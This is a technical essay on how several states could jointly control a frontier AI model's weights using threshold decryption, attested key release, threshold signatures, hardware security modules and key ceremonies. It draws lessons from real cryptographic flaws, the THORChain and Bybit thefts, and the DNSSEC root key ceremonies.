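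Plain ElGamal has another weakness, which matters when the members approve some requests and refuse others. Suppose an insider wants a checkpoint that the members would never release. The insider takes the checkpoint's wrapped key (u, c), doubles c, and submits the new pair as the key to a harmless test file. The quorum opens it and returns 2k, which the insider halves to recover k. The insider can completely hide the pair's origin by also multiplying u by a power of g and c by the same power of P.

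Victor Shoup and Rosario Gennaro designed a version that prevents this. Whoever wraps a key must attach a proof that they know r, computed over u and c, and members refuse any request whose proof fails. The insider never knew r, so they cannot produce a valid proof for an altered pair. In the original scheme, the proof also covers a label, which could carry the checkpoint's name and release conditions.

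Das, Ren and Yang strengthened this scheme in *Adaptively Secure Threshold ElGamal Decryption from DDH* against an attacker who chooses which members to corrupt while the protocol runs. Each member's share becomes three numbers instead of one. In their test, written in Python on an Apple M4 chip, a member computed its part in 3.9 milliseconds, and the part and its proof took up 288 bytes. Combining the parts took 182 milliseconds at a threshold parameter of 64, far larger than nine states would need. The computation is therefore trivial, and almost all the delay in opening a checkpoint would come from people deciding whether to open it.

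### Where the data key appears

In the scheme Das and colleagues describe, members publish their parts and a combiner multiplies them together. Publishing the parts suits an election, where everyone should learn the total. With a checkpoint, anyone who had the wrapped key could use six published parts to recover the data key, and anyone who also had the encrypted file could recover the model. Members therefore have to send their parts secretly to one place, and whoever controls that place gets the data key.

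This is still much safer than rebuilding the project key there, because a dishonest operator who copies the data key can open only one checkpoint. But the members can't take the data key back, and it will always open every copy of that checkpoint. A quorum that agrees to a single use has therefore in practice given the machine's operator permanent access, unless something prevents the operator from seeing the key.

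The members could in principle keep even the data key in shares. Brandão and Peralta's call for threshold schemes allows decryption methods whose output stays in shares. The members would then have to run AES jointly, on 125 billion blocks for a 2-terabyte file. Brandão and Peralta note that ordinary ciphers are poorly suited to joint computation. Some machine would still have to receive the decrypted weights afterwards.

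### Releasing the key to a machine

The practical answer is to send the parts to a machine whose operator can't read them. This uses attestation, a signed statement by a chip about its identity and the software it is running. For a six-of-nine project, the protocol could go as follows:

1. The machine starts the approved software in a protected mode and generates a new key pair, keeping the private half inside.
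2. The chip signs a statement that contains a hash of the software, the firmware versions, the security settings and the new public key.
3. The machine sends the statement and the wrapped data key to a key server run by each member.
4. Each server checks the chip's signature, compares the statement with a list that the members have agreed, and confirms that its own government has approved the release.
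5. Each server computes its part and proof, and encrypts both to the machine's public key.
6. The machine decrypts the parts, checks the proofs, combines any six and opens the checkpoint.

Cloud companies already sell the single-owner version of this. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, normally answers a request to decrypt a data key by returning the readable key. If the request includes an attestation document, AWS encrypts the key with the public key in that document. According to AWS's instructions, the field for the readable key is then empty, so an operator who intercepts the reply can't read the key.

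Microsoft's *Secure Key Release feature with AKV and Azure Confidential Computing (ACC)* describes a similar service, in which the owner attaches a release policy when creating the key. The sample policy accepts any virtual machine that uses a certain AMD protection feature and meets Azure's standard, but it does not check which application is running. A joint project would need a far stricter policy, because an approved machine could otherwise run a program that copies the weights to a disk. Before approving a program, the members would have to read its source code, compile it themselves and confirm that they all get the same hash.

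The key servers should also verify the attestation separately. If nine servers all relied on one verifier, whoever ran it could get a false machine approved by all of them. Independent verifiers remove that weakness, though they all still depend on the chip maker's signature and on the chip resisting attack. Microsoft stated in 2024 that its key store accepted only statements checked by its own attestation service, but its *Azure Key Vault secure key release policy grammar* says other services may work if they use the expected format.

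Google's Aggregation Service, which produced advertising statistics from encrypted reports using software that ran inside protected machines, also divided the key. Organisations called coordinators kept a list of hashes of approved software and controlled access to the decryption keys, according to Google's *How it works*. Accenture, the consulting firm that ran one coordinator on Amazon's cloud, says that two coordinators each held part of the decryption key. This was a two-of-two quorum, so either coordinator could block a release and the loss of either would stop the service. Google's *Validating the security of the Aggregation Service* reports that the security firm NCC Group found no flaws in the design. Google has since decided to retire the advertising features that used the service, and its *Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies* gives low adoption as a reason.

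Sui, a blockchain network, has a full m-of-n version. A relay forwards each request to a committee of key servers and collects encrypted partial responses until it has enough. It checks each response, combines them by Lagrange interpolation and returns an encrypted result, which only the client can decrypt, so the relay never sees the key.

ElGamal allows this too. Let Q be the machine's public key. Each member picks a random t_i and sends the relay the pair g^(t_i) and d_i × Q^(t_i). The relay raises both halves of each pair to the power λ_i and multiplies the pairs together. The result is g^T and u^x × Q^T, where T is the sum of the λ_i × t_i. This is an ordinary ElGamal encryption of u^x, which only the machine can open. The relay could therefore be located in the host state without giving the host anything to steal, although the relay could still refuse to forward messages.

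### Restarts during training

Saving a checkpoint needs no quorum, but a training run also has to read its own checkpoints. When a chip or cable fails, the cluster normally returns to the last checkpoint and continues from there. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) recounts that Meta's 2024 training run for Llama 3 used 16,384 GPUs and had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours.

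Newer and larger runs fail more often. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day in a recurring job at Meta with about 32,000 GPUs. At eight GPUs per server, the usual number, that is about nine interruptions a day. For 100,000 GPUs, the paper gives an interval of 18 minutes between failures, or 80 failures a day.

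No group of governments could deliberate that often. Even if six of them answered every request within an hour, the largest cluster could wait up to an hour after every 18 minutes of training. Automatic key servers could answer in seconds, but governments that let them approve 80 requests a day without human involvement would be giving standing consent, and an outage at four of the nine servers would halt the run. Officials who approved the requests by hand would soon follow instructions without thinking, like the election trustees that Benaloh and colleagues describe.

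The data keys for recent checkpoints therefore have to stay available inside the cluster. The members would approve a run once, at the start. A few attested machines would then hold the keys in memory and send them to any replacement machine that passed the same attestation check.

*Confidential Consortium Framework* (2023) describes an existing Microsoft system built on this pattern, for organisations that share records without trusting each other. Its machine operators are separate from the consortium members who control the system. Attested machines share the key that encrypts the records, according to Microsoft's documentation. They also store a copy of that key encrypted with a wrapping key, which they split among the members in k-of-n shares. The members' shares are needed only if too many machines fail for the rest to keep the service running. The members must then vote to accept the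 recovery and submit their shares, according to Microsoft's recovery instructions.

A joint project should avoid two features of Microsoft's system. When the system changes its encryption key, it encrypts the old key under the new one, so the latest shares can open the entire history. That is convenient for records, but in a training run one approval would open every earlier checkpoint. The system also rebuilds the wrapping key from the members' shares, a step that threshold decryption avoids.

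Some restarts need no stored checkpoint. In Salpekar and colleagues' system, several groups of GPUs each hold a full copy of the model. When one group fails, the others continue, and the recovering GPUs fetch the current state directly from them. This cut the stall after a failure from 10 minutes to 3 and raised the share of time spent training from 44% to 80%. Because the weights pass between machines without anyone using a data key, checking each replacement machine matters more than encrypting the checkpoint file. Not every failure requires a replacement. *Leto* (2026) cites a study of 19 large training jobs at ByteDance in which restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures.

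How long the cluster should keep old data keys depends on how late engineers discover errors. In the run with 32,000 GPUs, numerical faults caused 37 interruptions, including some from chips that silently produced wrong results. Salpekar and colleagues traced these to seven servers in investigations that took from several hours to several days. In one case the cause was 32 consecutive weights, out of 2 trillion, that had suddenly jumped to enormous values. Engineers investigating such faults need checkpoints from several days earlier, and sometimes need to look at individual weights. If the cluster deleted each data key after a week, most of this work could continue without a quorum, and older checkpoints would need six members to open.

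Keeping the keys away from the operator requires the training machines to run in confidential mode. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, holds that this mode could in principle be used from a model's first training run onwards, although running a finished model this way is easier. In tests on eight of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) found that confidential mode slowed training by about 10 to 13%, entirely because of encrypting the traffic between chips. With a less precise number format, the slowdown rose to 24%. A slowdown of 10 to 13% would add five to seven days to a 54-day run, far more time than encrypting checkpoints adds.

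This concedes a lot to the host state. During the run, the secrecy of recent checkpoints depends on the machines in its data centre instead of on six governments. Those machines contain the current weights anyway, and *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) explains that Nvidia's confidential mode leaves them unencrypted in the memory beside the processor. A stolen data key would still make it easier for the host to steal the weights, because the key is only 32 bytes long and could leave the building unnoticed, and it would open any encrypted copy of that checkpoint that the host had already set aside.

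The members also lose the power to stop a run by withholding their shares, because the cluster no longer needs the shares. They could recover some of that power by having the keys expire. Google's advertising machines kept decryption keys for eight hours before they had to fetch them again. A training cluster could need a fresh approval every day or every week, and four members could then end the run by declining to renew. The expiry would work only if the cluster's software deleted the keys on time, and a host that had already extracted them could continue without approval.

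## Threshold signatures that authorise a deployment

A signature lets a machine check that a quorum has approved the model, settings and software it is about to run, and refuse anything else. Unlike encryption, it does not hide what it covers. The members would create a second divided key for signing, in the same way as the project key. Using separate keys prevents a flaw in one protocol from exposing the other protocol's key, and lets the members set a different threshold for deployments.

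### FROST, step by step

The best-documented threshold signature scheme is FROST, which produces ordinary Schnorr signatures. *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024) describes it in enough detail for programmers to build compatible versions. One variant produces signatures that existing software for Ed25519, a very common signature type, can verify. A server would need only one public key, and would check a signature made jointly by several governments in the same way as one from a single signer.

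Let x be the private signing key, P = g^x the public key and s_i member i's share. A coordinator passes messages between the members but holds no secrets. Signing takes two rounds, the first of which is step 1:

1. Each participating member picks two random numbers, a_i and b_i, called nonces. It keeps them secret and sends the coordinator the commitments A_i = g^(a_i) and B_i = g^(b_i).
2. The coordinator sends every participant the message and the full list of commitments.
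3. Each member computes a binding factor ρ_i for every participant by hashing the public key, the message, the list of commitments and that participant's number.
4. Each member multiplies together all the values A_i × B_i^(ρ_i) to get R, then hashes R, P and the message to get a number e, called the challenge.
5. Each member sends back its partial signature, z_i = a_i + b_i × ρ_i + λ_i × s_i × e, where λ_i is its Lagrange coefficient, and deletes its nonces.
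6. The coordinator adds the partial signatures to get z. The finished signature is the pair (R, z).

Anyone can verify the signature by recomputing e and checking that g^z = R × P^e. The equation holds because the nonce terms in z add up to the exponent that produces R from g, and the shares multiplied by their coefficients add up to x. This is the same equation that verifies a Schnorr signature made by one person.

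In the three-of-five example, the private key is 7 and the public key is 224. Suppose members 1, 3 and 5 sign, and the hashes give a challenge of 10 and the binding factors in the table below. All numbers in the table are modulo 31.

| Member | Nonces a and b | Binding factor ρ | a + b × ρ | Coefficient × share × 10 | Partial signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 and 8 | 5 | 12 | 30 | 11 |
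| 3 | 11 and 4 | 9 | 16 | 27 | 12 |
| 5 | 6 and 17 | 2 | 9 | 13 | 22 |

The partial signatures add up to 45, so z is 14 modulo 31. The commitments combine to give R = 89. A verifier computes 13¹⁴ and 89 × 224¹⁰. Both equal 105 modulo 311, so the signature is valid.

The binding factors prevent an attack on earlier schemes that had only one nonce per signer. An attacker who opened many signing sessions at once could combine the partial signatures into a valid signature on a message that nobody had approved. In FROST, a partial signature works only with the message and list of commitments it was made for.

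One false partial signature makes the combined signature invalid, but the coordinator can identify the sender by checking each partial signature against that member's public value g^(s_i), then start again with another member. In a six-of-nine project, this works as long as six members cooperate. A silent member is harder to deal with, because the coordinator can't tell a refusal from a broken connection. A dishonest coordinator can block a signature but can't forge one, even with help from five members.

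### Why nonces must never repeat

Suppose a signer holds the private key x = 7 and uses the nonce 6 for two different messages. If the challenges are 10 and 4, the two values of z are 14 and 3. Subtracting the second from the first removes the nonce and leaves 11 = 6 × x modulo 31, so anyone who sees both signatures can work out that x is 7.

Each FROST signer uses two nonces per signature, so reusing the same pair reveals the signer's share after three partial signatures instead of two. The three signatures give three equations with three unknowns, which are the two nonces and the share. An attacker who recovered six members' shares this way would have the whole key.

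Ordinary Ed25519 software avoids repeating a nonce by computing it from the message and the private key. FROST signers can't do this because a dishonest participant could request a signature on the same message again with new commitments, which would change the challenge while the honest signer's nonces stayed the same. Connolly and colleagues therefore require fresh random numbers every time. Even then, a signing server may reuse nonces if a technician restores it from a backup taken between the two rounds.

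### BLS, ECDSA and separate signatures

BLS signatures don't use nonces. Each member raises a number derived from the message to the power of its key share, and a combiner merges the results with Lagrange coefficients, much as in threshold decryption. Members can sign at different times, without knowing who else will take part. However, verification requires an operation called a pairing, which fewer devices support.

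ECDSA is more widely supported but much harder to split among members. Its formula multiplies the private key by the inverse of a secret nonce. When both numbers exist only as shares, the members need extra protocols to multiply them without revealing either one. Most of the serious flaws described below were in those protocols.

None of these threshold schemes is a NIST standard yet. By mid-October 2026, research teams had presented 60 preliminary proposals in response to NIST's call, including FROST, threshold BLS, several versions of threshold ECDSA and various quantum-resistant schemes. The full submissions, with code and test results, are still to come.

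The members could also sign separately. Petrie and Aarne (2025) give a short program for this in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. The device stores each authorised party's public key, counts the valid signatures from different signers, and accepts the request when the count reaches k.

A list of separate signatures shows who approved a deployment. A finished FROST signature looks the same whichever six members made it, so if six secretly approved a deployment, the other three could not tell from the signature who they were. A list also needs no joint key generation, and each state can use its own equipment. With a list, different decisions can require different numbers of signatures from the same nine keys, whereas FROST needs a separate divided key for each threshold. Petrie and Aarne suggest a supermajority for replacing a whole system and a smaller majority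 for adjusting a setting within agreed limits.

The extra size of separate signatures hardly matters, since six Ed25519 signatures take up 384 bytes. Their main drawback is that every machine needs a new list of keys when the membership changes, whereas a threshold key can be reshared without changing its public half. Separate signatures are probably the better choice for servers that the project programs itself. A threshold signature makes more sense for existing hardware that accepts only one signature.

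### What the members should sign

Software companies have begun signing models to protect customers from altered copies. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has published a format for this called OpenSSF Model Signing. The signing program hashes every file in the model and lists each file's path and hash in a manifest, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains. The program then signs the manifest, which is tiny compared with the model.

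*Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced free software for signing models of any size. By July 2025, two large model libraries, NVIDIA's NGC and Google's Kaggle, had adopted its format, according to OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025).

Permission to deploy has to cover more than a model's origin and integrity, because the same weights can be acceptable on one system and dangerous on another. A joint project's manifest could have these fields:

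| Field | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| Hashes of the encrypted weights and the wrapped data key | Running a different or altered model |
| Hashes of the server software and its settings | Running the approved model without its safety filters |
| Permitted site and the identities of its machines | Moving the deployment to other machines |
| Start and expiry dates | Running the model indefinitely after one vote |
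| Counter | Using an old approval after the members have replaced it |

Hashing the encrypted file lets each state check the manifest without being able to read the weights. The wrapped key must also be included because someone can construct an AES-GCM file that decrypts without error to different contents under two different keys. The encrypted file and the wrapped key together determine exactly which weights decryption produces.

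Engineers often convert weights to a less precise number format before deployment to save memory. This changes every hash, so the members have to approve the converted file. An attested machine could do the conversion, encrypt the result, and sign a statement linking the converted file to the original checkpoint.

The counter works like the version number that stops a phone from going back to older software. Each machine stores the highest number it has accepted and rejects any manifest with a lower one. An operator could get round this by never giving the machine the new manifest, so approvals also need to expire. Expiry requires a clock that the operator can't set back. Petrie and Aarne mention counting the chip's processing cycles instead, but an operator could then delay expiry by leaving the chip idle.

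The site is harder to check because attestation identifies a chip but does not prove which building it is in. The members would have to record the chips at each site and have inspectors confirm that they are still there.

### What enforces the signature

The natural place for the check is the loader, which reads the weights from storage and copies them into the accelerators. However, anyone who controls an ordinary server can replace its loader with one that skips the check. Attestation makes this harder, because the members' key servers would withhold the data key from a machine with a replaced loader. The members could then refuse a deployment either when asked to sign the manifest or when asked to release the key.

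The accelerator's firmware, the basic software built into the chip and its components, is harder for an operator to replace. Many devices already have secure boot, which accepts only firmware signed by the manufacturer. Petrie and Aarne suggest that modified firmware could stop a chip from working unless it regularly received a new licence. Chip makers would have to cooperate, since only they can sign the firmware. A host state with a laboratory might still defeat the signature check by briefly disturbing the chip's voltage during the check, which can make a chip without protection accept a false signature.

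Petrie and Aarne propose flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), which add a separate processor that monitors the accelerator and can block its work. A sealed enclosure around both would reveal tampering or, in a stronger version, permanently disable the chip in response. The processor would accept new rules only when k of n parties had signed them. Each licence would specify the oldest acceptable version of the rules, so an operator could ignore an update only until its current licence expired, which could take up to three months with three-month licences. Shorter licences would reduce this delay but create more work for operators. One-way network links could deliver licences without letting data out.

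Under a six-of-nine rule, this arrangement would let any four members shut down the host's accelerators by refusing to renew the licences. Petrie and Aarne discuss a permanent minimum set of rules under which the chips would keep running at reduced speed, whatever the other parties did. A host state would probably insist on something like it, but nobody could then repair a security flaw in the minimum rules without the host's cooperation.

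In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne estimated that chips with built-in flexHEG would displace other chips in frontier AI 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer started work. Adding parts to existing accelerators might take two to four years if it went smoothly. A joint project that began training before this hardware was available would have to rely on loaders and attestation.

None of these checks stops someone who has the decrypted weights and ordinary chips.

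### Flaws in threshold ECDSA

Cryptographers have proved schemes of this kind secure, but programs that implement them have repeatedly had security flaws. In 2023 the security firm Verichains disclosed attacks called TSSHOCK, which extract the private key from threshold ECDSA software. Most implementations of three leading protocols were vulnerable, although several had passed multiple security audits.

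Another flaw in 2023 affected a different design, which uses oblivious transfer to multiply the shared secrets. Trail of Bits' *Don’t overextend your Oblivious Transfer* (2023) describes how one dishonest signer could make signing sessions fail selectively, learn the other signers' secrets from the failures, and eventually recover the key.

Newer software has had similar problems. GCVE's *CVE-2025-66016*, an entry in a public vulnerability database, records a missing check in a library for a more recent protocol. Until the developers fixed this, a single signer could reconstruct the full private key. Trail of Bits' *NEAR One Robust ECDSA* (2026) reports that a February 2026 review of another implementation found two serious ways to extract the key.

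In May 2026 an attacker used flaws like these to steal about $10.7 million from THORChain, a network for exchanging cryptocurrencies. About two thirds of the members of a THORChain signing committee must sign, as in a six-of-nine quorum. THORChain (2026) reported that the attacker joined as an ordinary signer on 13 May and emptied one of the network's five vaults two days later.

The software required each signer to publish a large number that was the product of two secret primes. The attacker instead published a product of many small primes, which the software did not check for. The attacker then made 864 signing sessions fail, and two further flaws caused these sessions to leak pieces of the other signers' shares until the attacker could reconstruct the key. The attacker then signed alone, and THORChain found that the resulting signatures were indistinguishable from genuine ones. The network's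 automatic defences halted trading only after the money had been taken.

Developers of the original software had fixed all three flaws in 2023 and 2024, but THORChain was still using an older version. Its engineers had judged each flaw too minor for an emergency upgrade, and nobody had published a way to combine them. Vaults that used EdDSA, the Schnorr-type family that includes Ed25519, were not vulnerable.

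For a project of nine states, this is a strong reason to choose FROST or separate signatures over threshold ECDSA. A member state is a more capable attacker than a lone thief and can spend years looking for a flaw. However, the project would sign perhaps a few dozen approvals a year, so hundreds of failed sessions would be obvious.

FROST software has had flaws too. Trail of Bits' *Breaking the shared key in threshold signature schemes* (2024) reports that in several implementations, including some of FROST, one member could secretly raise the threshold during key generation by using a polynomial with more coefficients than the rules allowed, because the software didn't count them. The attacker learns nothing about the key from this, but six members may no longer be able to use it. Counting the commitments to the coefficients prevents the attack. The members should also make test signatures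 with several groups of six before they rely on the key.

### The Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025, thieves took more than $1.4 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, in the largest cryptocurrency theft on record. They did not need a flaw in the signatures. The US Federal Bureau of Investigation attributed the theft to North Korea, according to Reuters' *FBI says North Korea was responsible for $1.5 billion ByBit hack* (2025).

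Bybit kept the money in a wallet that required three people to sign each transaction separately. According to *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025), the thieves obtained all three signatures by breaking into the computer of a developer at Safe, the company whose website Bybit used to prepare transactions, and altering the site's code. Finance Magnates' *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds* dates the change to 19 February, two days before the theft. The altered code behaved normally unless a transaction came from one of the targeted wallets.

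When Bybit's staff prepared a routine transfer, the site displayed the correct details but sent a different transaction to their signing devices. The transaction they signed replaced the program controlling the wallet with one written by the thieves. After each signature, the site's code restored the original details on the page, so the next signer saw nothing wrong.

The signers could have detected the fraud on their signing devices, but the details were hard to read. An important clue was a field that contained 1 instead of the usual 0, but Bybit had approved a legitimate transaction with a 1 there the month before. Rivas and colleagues concluded that the signers had trusted the website and approved the request without checking its contents carefully. They recommended devices that display requests in readable form and suggested that an automatic check against fixed rules might have stopped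 the theft.

A threshold signature would not have helped Bybit, because the three signers would have approved the same false request. The same could happen to nine governments that all viewed manifests through one contractor's software. An attacker could show them an approved research model while their devices signed the release of a different one.

Each state can defend against this by checking the request independently. Its own software would download the encrypted file, recompute the hash and compare it with the one in the manifest. At 2 gigabytes per second, hashing a 2-terabyte file takes about 17 minutes, and the state doesn't need to keep a copy. An official would then read the manifest on a signing device with no connection to the software used to prepare it. The device should receive the whole manifest, not just its hash, so it can display the site, the dates and the model's name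 in plain words. FROST suits this because it signs the full message. Connolly and colleagues also advise signers to check what they are signing, so that nobody can use them to approve arbitrary messages.

Under a six-of-nine rule, up to five states can use the same software. An attacker who corrupts it still can't obtain a quorum, provided the other four states check properly and refuse.

Matching hashes prove only that the states have the same file. To decide whether the model is safe to deploy, they also need test results for those exact weights, so the manifest should include a hash of the test report.

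## Hardware security modules and key ceremonies

Each member state has to store its shares of the project key and the signing key securely. On an ordinary computer, an intruder can copy a 32-byte share in an instant and leave no trace. Banks keep such secrets in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that stores keys and uses them only under set rules. An application sends the HSM a message to sign or a wrapped key to decrypt, and the HSM returns the result without revealing its own key. APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025) explains that an HSM can destroy the key automatically if it detects tampering. Benaloh and colleagues note that HSMs can also log each use of a key and sign the log, so a government could check what its own officials had decrypted.

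### What certification tests

Most buyers judge HSMs by FIPS 140-3, a US standard that Canada also uses. Independent laboratories test each device against one of four levels:

| Level | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| 1 | Approved algorithms that work correctly, with little physical protection |
| 2 | Tampering leaves visible traces, and the device checks each operator's role |
| 3 | The device checks each operator's identity and erases its secrets if someone opens the cover |
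| 4 | A protective envelope detects penetration from any direction, and the device withstands abnormal voltages and temperatures |

A certificate covers one device model running one version of its firmware. The laboratory checks that the device meets the standard, but it does not try to prove that the maker hasn't built in a back door. The US and Canadian governments issue the certificates. Forethought's plan would divide the key mainly as a precaution against the United States, so some members would probably want their own laboratories to test the devices too.

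### Quorum features in commercial HSMs

Several makers sell HSMs with an m-of-n feature, but they use the quorum for different purposes.

AWS CloudHSM, which rents out HSMs in Amazon's data centres, can require a quorum of users to approve a command. The HSM issues a token for the command, which at least two users must sign with their own private keys. The HSM carries out the command if it verifies enough signatures. Customers can apply this rule to managing users and to managing and using keys. Administrators can change the required number of approvals only if at least the current number of them approve.

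In Azure Managed HSM, the quorum protects what Microsoft calls the security domain, an encrypted backup file that the customer needs to rebuild the HSM after a disaster. According to Microsoft's *Quickstart*, to activate the HSM, the customer supplies three to ten public keys and chooses how many of the matching private keys are needed to open the file. The service splits the file's encryption key using Shamir's scheme, so nine states could set a genuine six-of-nine quorum.

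That quorum has no role in everyday decryption, which any authorised user can request alone. An administrator can also bypass it by downloading the security domain again under a new set of keys, an option Microsoft offers for customers who have lost the old ones. A dishonest administrator could supply keys that they alone control and then, with a backup of the HSM's keys, rebuild the HSM elsewhere. Microsoft recommends setting an alert for the download command.

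Thales Luna HSMs divide login secrets among several people, each of whom holds a share on a small token and plugs it into a separate PIN entry device. In one Luna model, this device combines the shares and passes the complete secret to the HSM, which is "unaware of secret sharing", according to Thales' *MofN Secret Sharing (quorum or multi-person access control)*. An altered PIN entry device could therefore record the secret the first time a quorum used it. Entrust's nShield HSMs instead read the shares from smart cards and combine them inside the HSM.

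### Firmware that counts approvals

All these products keep the whole key inside the HSM. When firmware counts the approvals, it enforces a six-of-nine quorum with a single check that the count has reached six. Anyone who can change or bypass that check can use the key without any approvals.

In threshold cryptography, no device has the whole key. An attacker who takes complete control of one HSM gets one share and needs five more.

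| | What the quorum controls | What enforces it | Where the whole key is |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS CloudHSM | Administration and, if the customer chooses, use of keys | Firmware | In the HSM |
| Azure Managed HSM | Restoring the HSM from backup | Shamir's scheme, plus control of the administrator role | In the HSM |
| Thales Luna | Logging in and restoring backups | Shares of a login secret | In the HSM |
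| Threshold cryptography | Every decryption or signature | Mathematics | Nowhere |

HSM firmware has had serious flaws. At the 2019 Black Hat security conference, Jean-Baptiste Bédrune and Gabriel Campana showed how an attacker could take over one maker's HSM through the network without logging in. They extracted all its secrets, then used a flaw in its firmware signature check to install their own firmware.

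An HSM's maker can also deliberately compromise it. In 1970, the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines. More than 100 governments used its products, and the two agencies rigged many of the machines so that the agencies could read the messages. A modern maker could compromise its HSMs with a signed firmware update, perhaps under a secret order from its own government. Cloud services add another party to trust. In Azure Managed HSM, the programs that control access to the HSM communicate only with programs signed by the same Microsoft key, according to Microsoft's *Key sovereignty, availability, performance, and scalability in Managed HSM*. This blocks programs that lack the signature, but not malicious programs signed by someone who can use that key.

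An early version of Estonia's internet voting system relied on a single HSM, which would decrypt the ballots only after several election officials inserted their electronic keys. Benaloh and colleagues point out that the secrecy of every vote still depended on that one device, and that backing up its key would create another copy to steal. Estonia could choose a device and a maker that its own government trusted, but nine states are unlikely to agree on one.

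### One HSM for each state

The states can combine threshold cryptography with HSMs so that they don't have to agree on a single device's maker or location. Each state buys an HSM from a maker it trusts, keeps it on its own territory and stores one share in it. The threshold scheme enforces the quorum among the states, and each HSM protects its share from thieves and from that state's own staff. A state can also use its HSM's quorum feature internally, for instance to require approval from both its defence ministry and its AI agency.

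Few companies make hardware security modules, so some states would buy from the same one. Under a six-of-nine rule, no maker should supply more than three of the devices. A maker that supplied four could block every release with one faulty update, and one that supplied six could decrypt the weights. Swiss Post takes a similar precaution with the software for its voting system. Benaloh and colleagues describe how the system creates keys on four machines running different operating systems, although Swiss Post controls all four.

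Ordinary HSM firmware supports a fixed list of operations, which rarely includes threshold protocols. Many HSMs accept custom firmware, though, and expensive models can run the owner's programs in a protected area. Entrust calls this feature CodeSafe, Thales calls it Functionality Modules, and the German maker Utimaco sells a development kit. These devices should be able to run FROST or threshold decryption, but the state would have to write or commission the program. The device's original certificate would not cover that program, and laboratories still have no threshold standard to test it against, although NIST published a report on the challenges of validating such schemes in 2019.

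Threshold decryption may also work on some unmodified HSMs. A member's part of a decryption uses the same calculation as Diffie–Hellman key exchange, which many HSMs already perform, so a member could load its share as an ordinary private key. But the HSM could not produce the proof that the part is correct, and the share would have to exist outside the device before it was loaded. Custom firmware avoids both problems.

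Protected areas in ordinary server processors are a cheaper alternative to HSMs. Benaloh and colleagues warn that these areas have weaker physical protection and a long record of leaks through side channels, such as timing and power use. They also lose their contents when the power fails. If the owner saves backups, someone could restore an old one to hide a use of the key from the log. An HSM is worth the cost for a share that a state may hold for decades.

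### The DNSSEC root key ceremony

The best-documented example of people from many countries jointly controlling a key comes from the internet's domain name system (DNS), which turns names such as example.org into numerical addresses. An extension called DNSSEC adds signatures so that software can detect altered answers. The signatures form a chain that begins with one key, the root key signing key. ICANN, the US non-profit that coordinates internet names, keeps this key through its affiliate Public Technical Identifiers (PTI).

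PTI has two secure sites, in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia, each with its own seven crypto officers. It usually holds a ceremony every three months, at which the root key signs the keys that the US company Verisign will use over the next quarter. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of a site's seven officers to take part to activate an HSM, and five of seven recovery shareholders to contribute to restore the key that protects the backups. Neither group may include anyone affiliated with PTI, ICANN or Verisign.

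PTI's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025) requires at least seven people in four roles to reach and activate an HSM. A typical ceremony goes as follows:

1. A month or two beforehand, Verisign sends IANA a file with the public keys to be signed.
2. The ceremony administrator and an internal witness open the safe room together.
3. Two safe controllers open the safes that contain the HSMs and the officers' deposit boxes.
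4. At least three crypto officers unlock their boxes with metal keys and take out the cards that activate the HSM.
5. The participants check that the file's hash matches the one Verisign sent, and the HSM signs the keys.
6. Staff switch off the HSM, seal the equipment in numbered bags and return it to the safes.

Everyone present at a DNSSEC keysigning ceremony checks each step, and IANA livestreams the ceremony, according to Schneier's *DNSSEC Keysigning Ceremony Postponed Because of Locked Safe* (2020). IANA also publishes the scripts, logs, photographs and independent auditors' reports, as listed in its *DNSSEC Information*.

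The officers' quorum depends on physical custody. The cards never leave the site, because IANA requires each site to store everything needed to activate the HSMs. The officers take home only the keys to their deposit boxes. The PIN doesn't protect the cards, because IANA's published policy sets it to 11223344 on every card. If the officers can't attend and the signatures are about to expire, IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025) instructs staff to film themselves and drill open the boxes. The operator can therefore use the key without the officers, but doing so would be hard to hide.

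### The 2020 ceremonies

On 11 February 2020, the day before the fortieth ceremony, staff in El Segundo found that one of the safes would not open. Some participants had already flown in. A locksmith drilled out the lock, as The Register (2020) reported, and the ceremony took place just over three days late. Each ceremony signs keys for a later quarter, so the delay did not interrupt the DNS.

The COVID-19 pandemic disrupted the next ceremony, in April. While IANA was weighing its options, Myasoedov (2020) warned on its mailing list that using credentials without their holders present would "shatter confidence" in the system. IANA moved the ceremony from Culpeper to El Segundo, where its staff stood in for four community representatives who had sent in their deposit-box keys, according to Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* (2020). The HSM signed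 keys for three quarters instead of one, so the next ceremony was not needed until February 2021.

IANA needs an emergency procedure because expired signatures would disrupt internet use worldwide. A stored checkpoint has no such deadline, so a joint AI project could do without emergency access and wait until six members were ready. The project should also let each state keep its whole share at home, because if all the shares were in safes in the host state, the host could drill the safes open.

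### The change of root key

On 11 October 2026 IANA switched to a new root key, only the second change since the first key went into use in 2010. *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, JPRS, reports that the switch went as planned, although ICANN was looking into reports that it had affected some systems. IANA will revoke the old key on 11 January 2027 and remove it in March.

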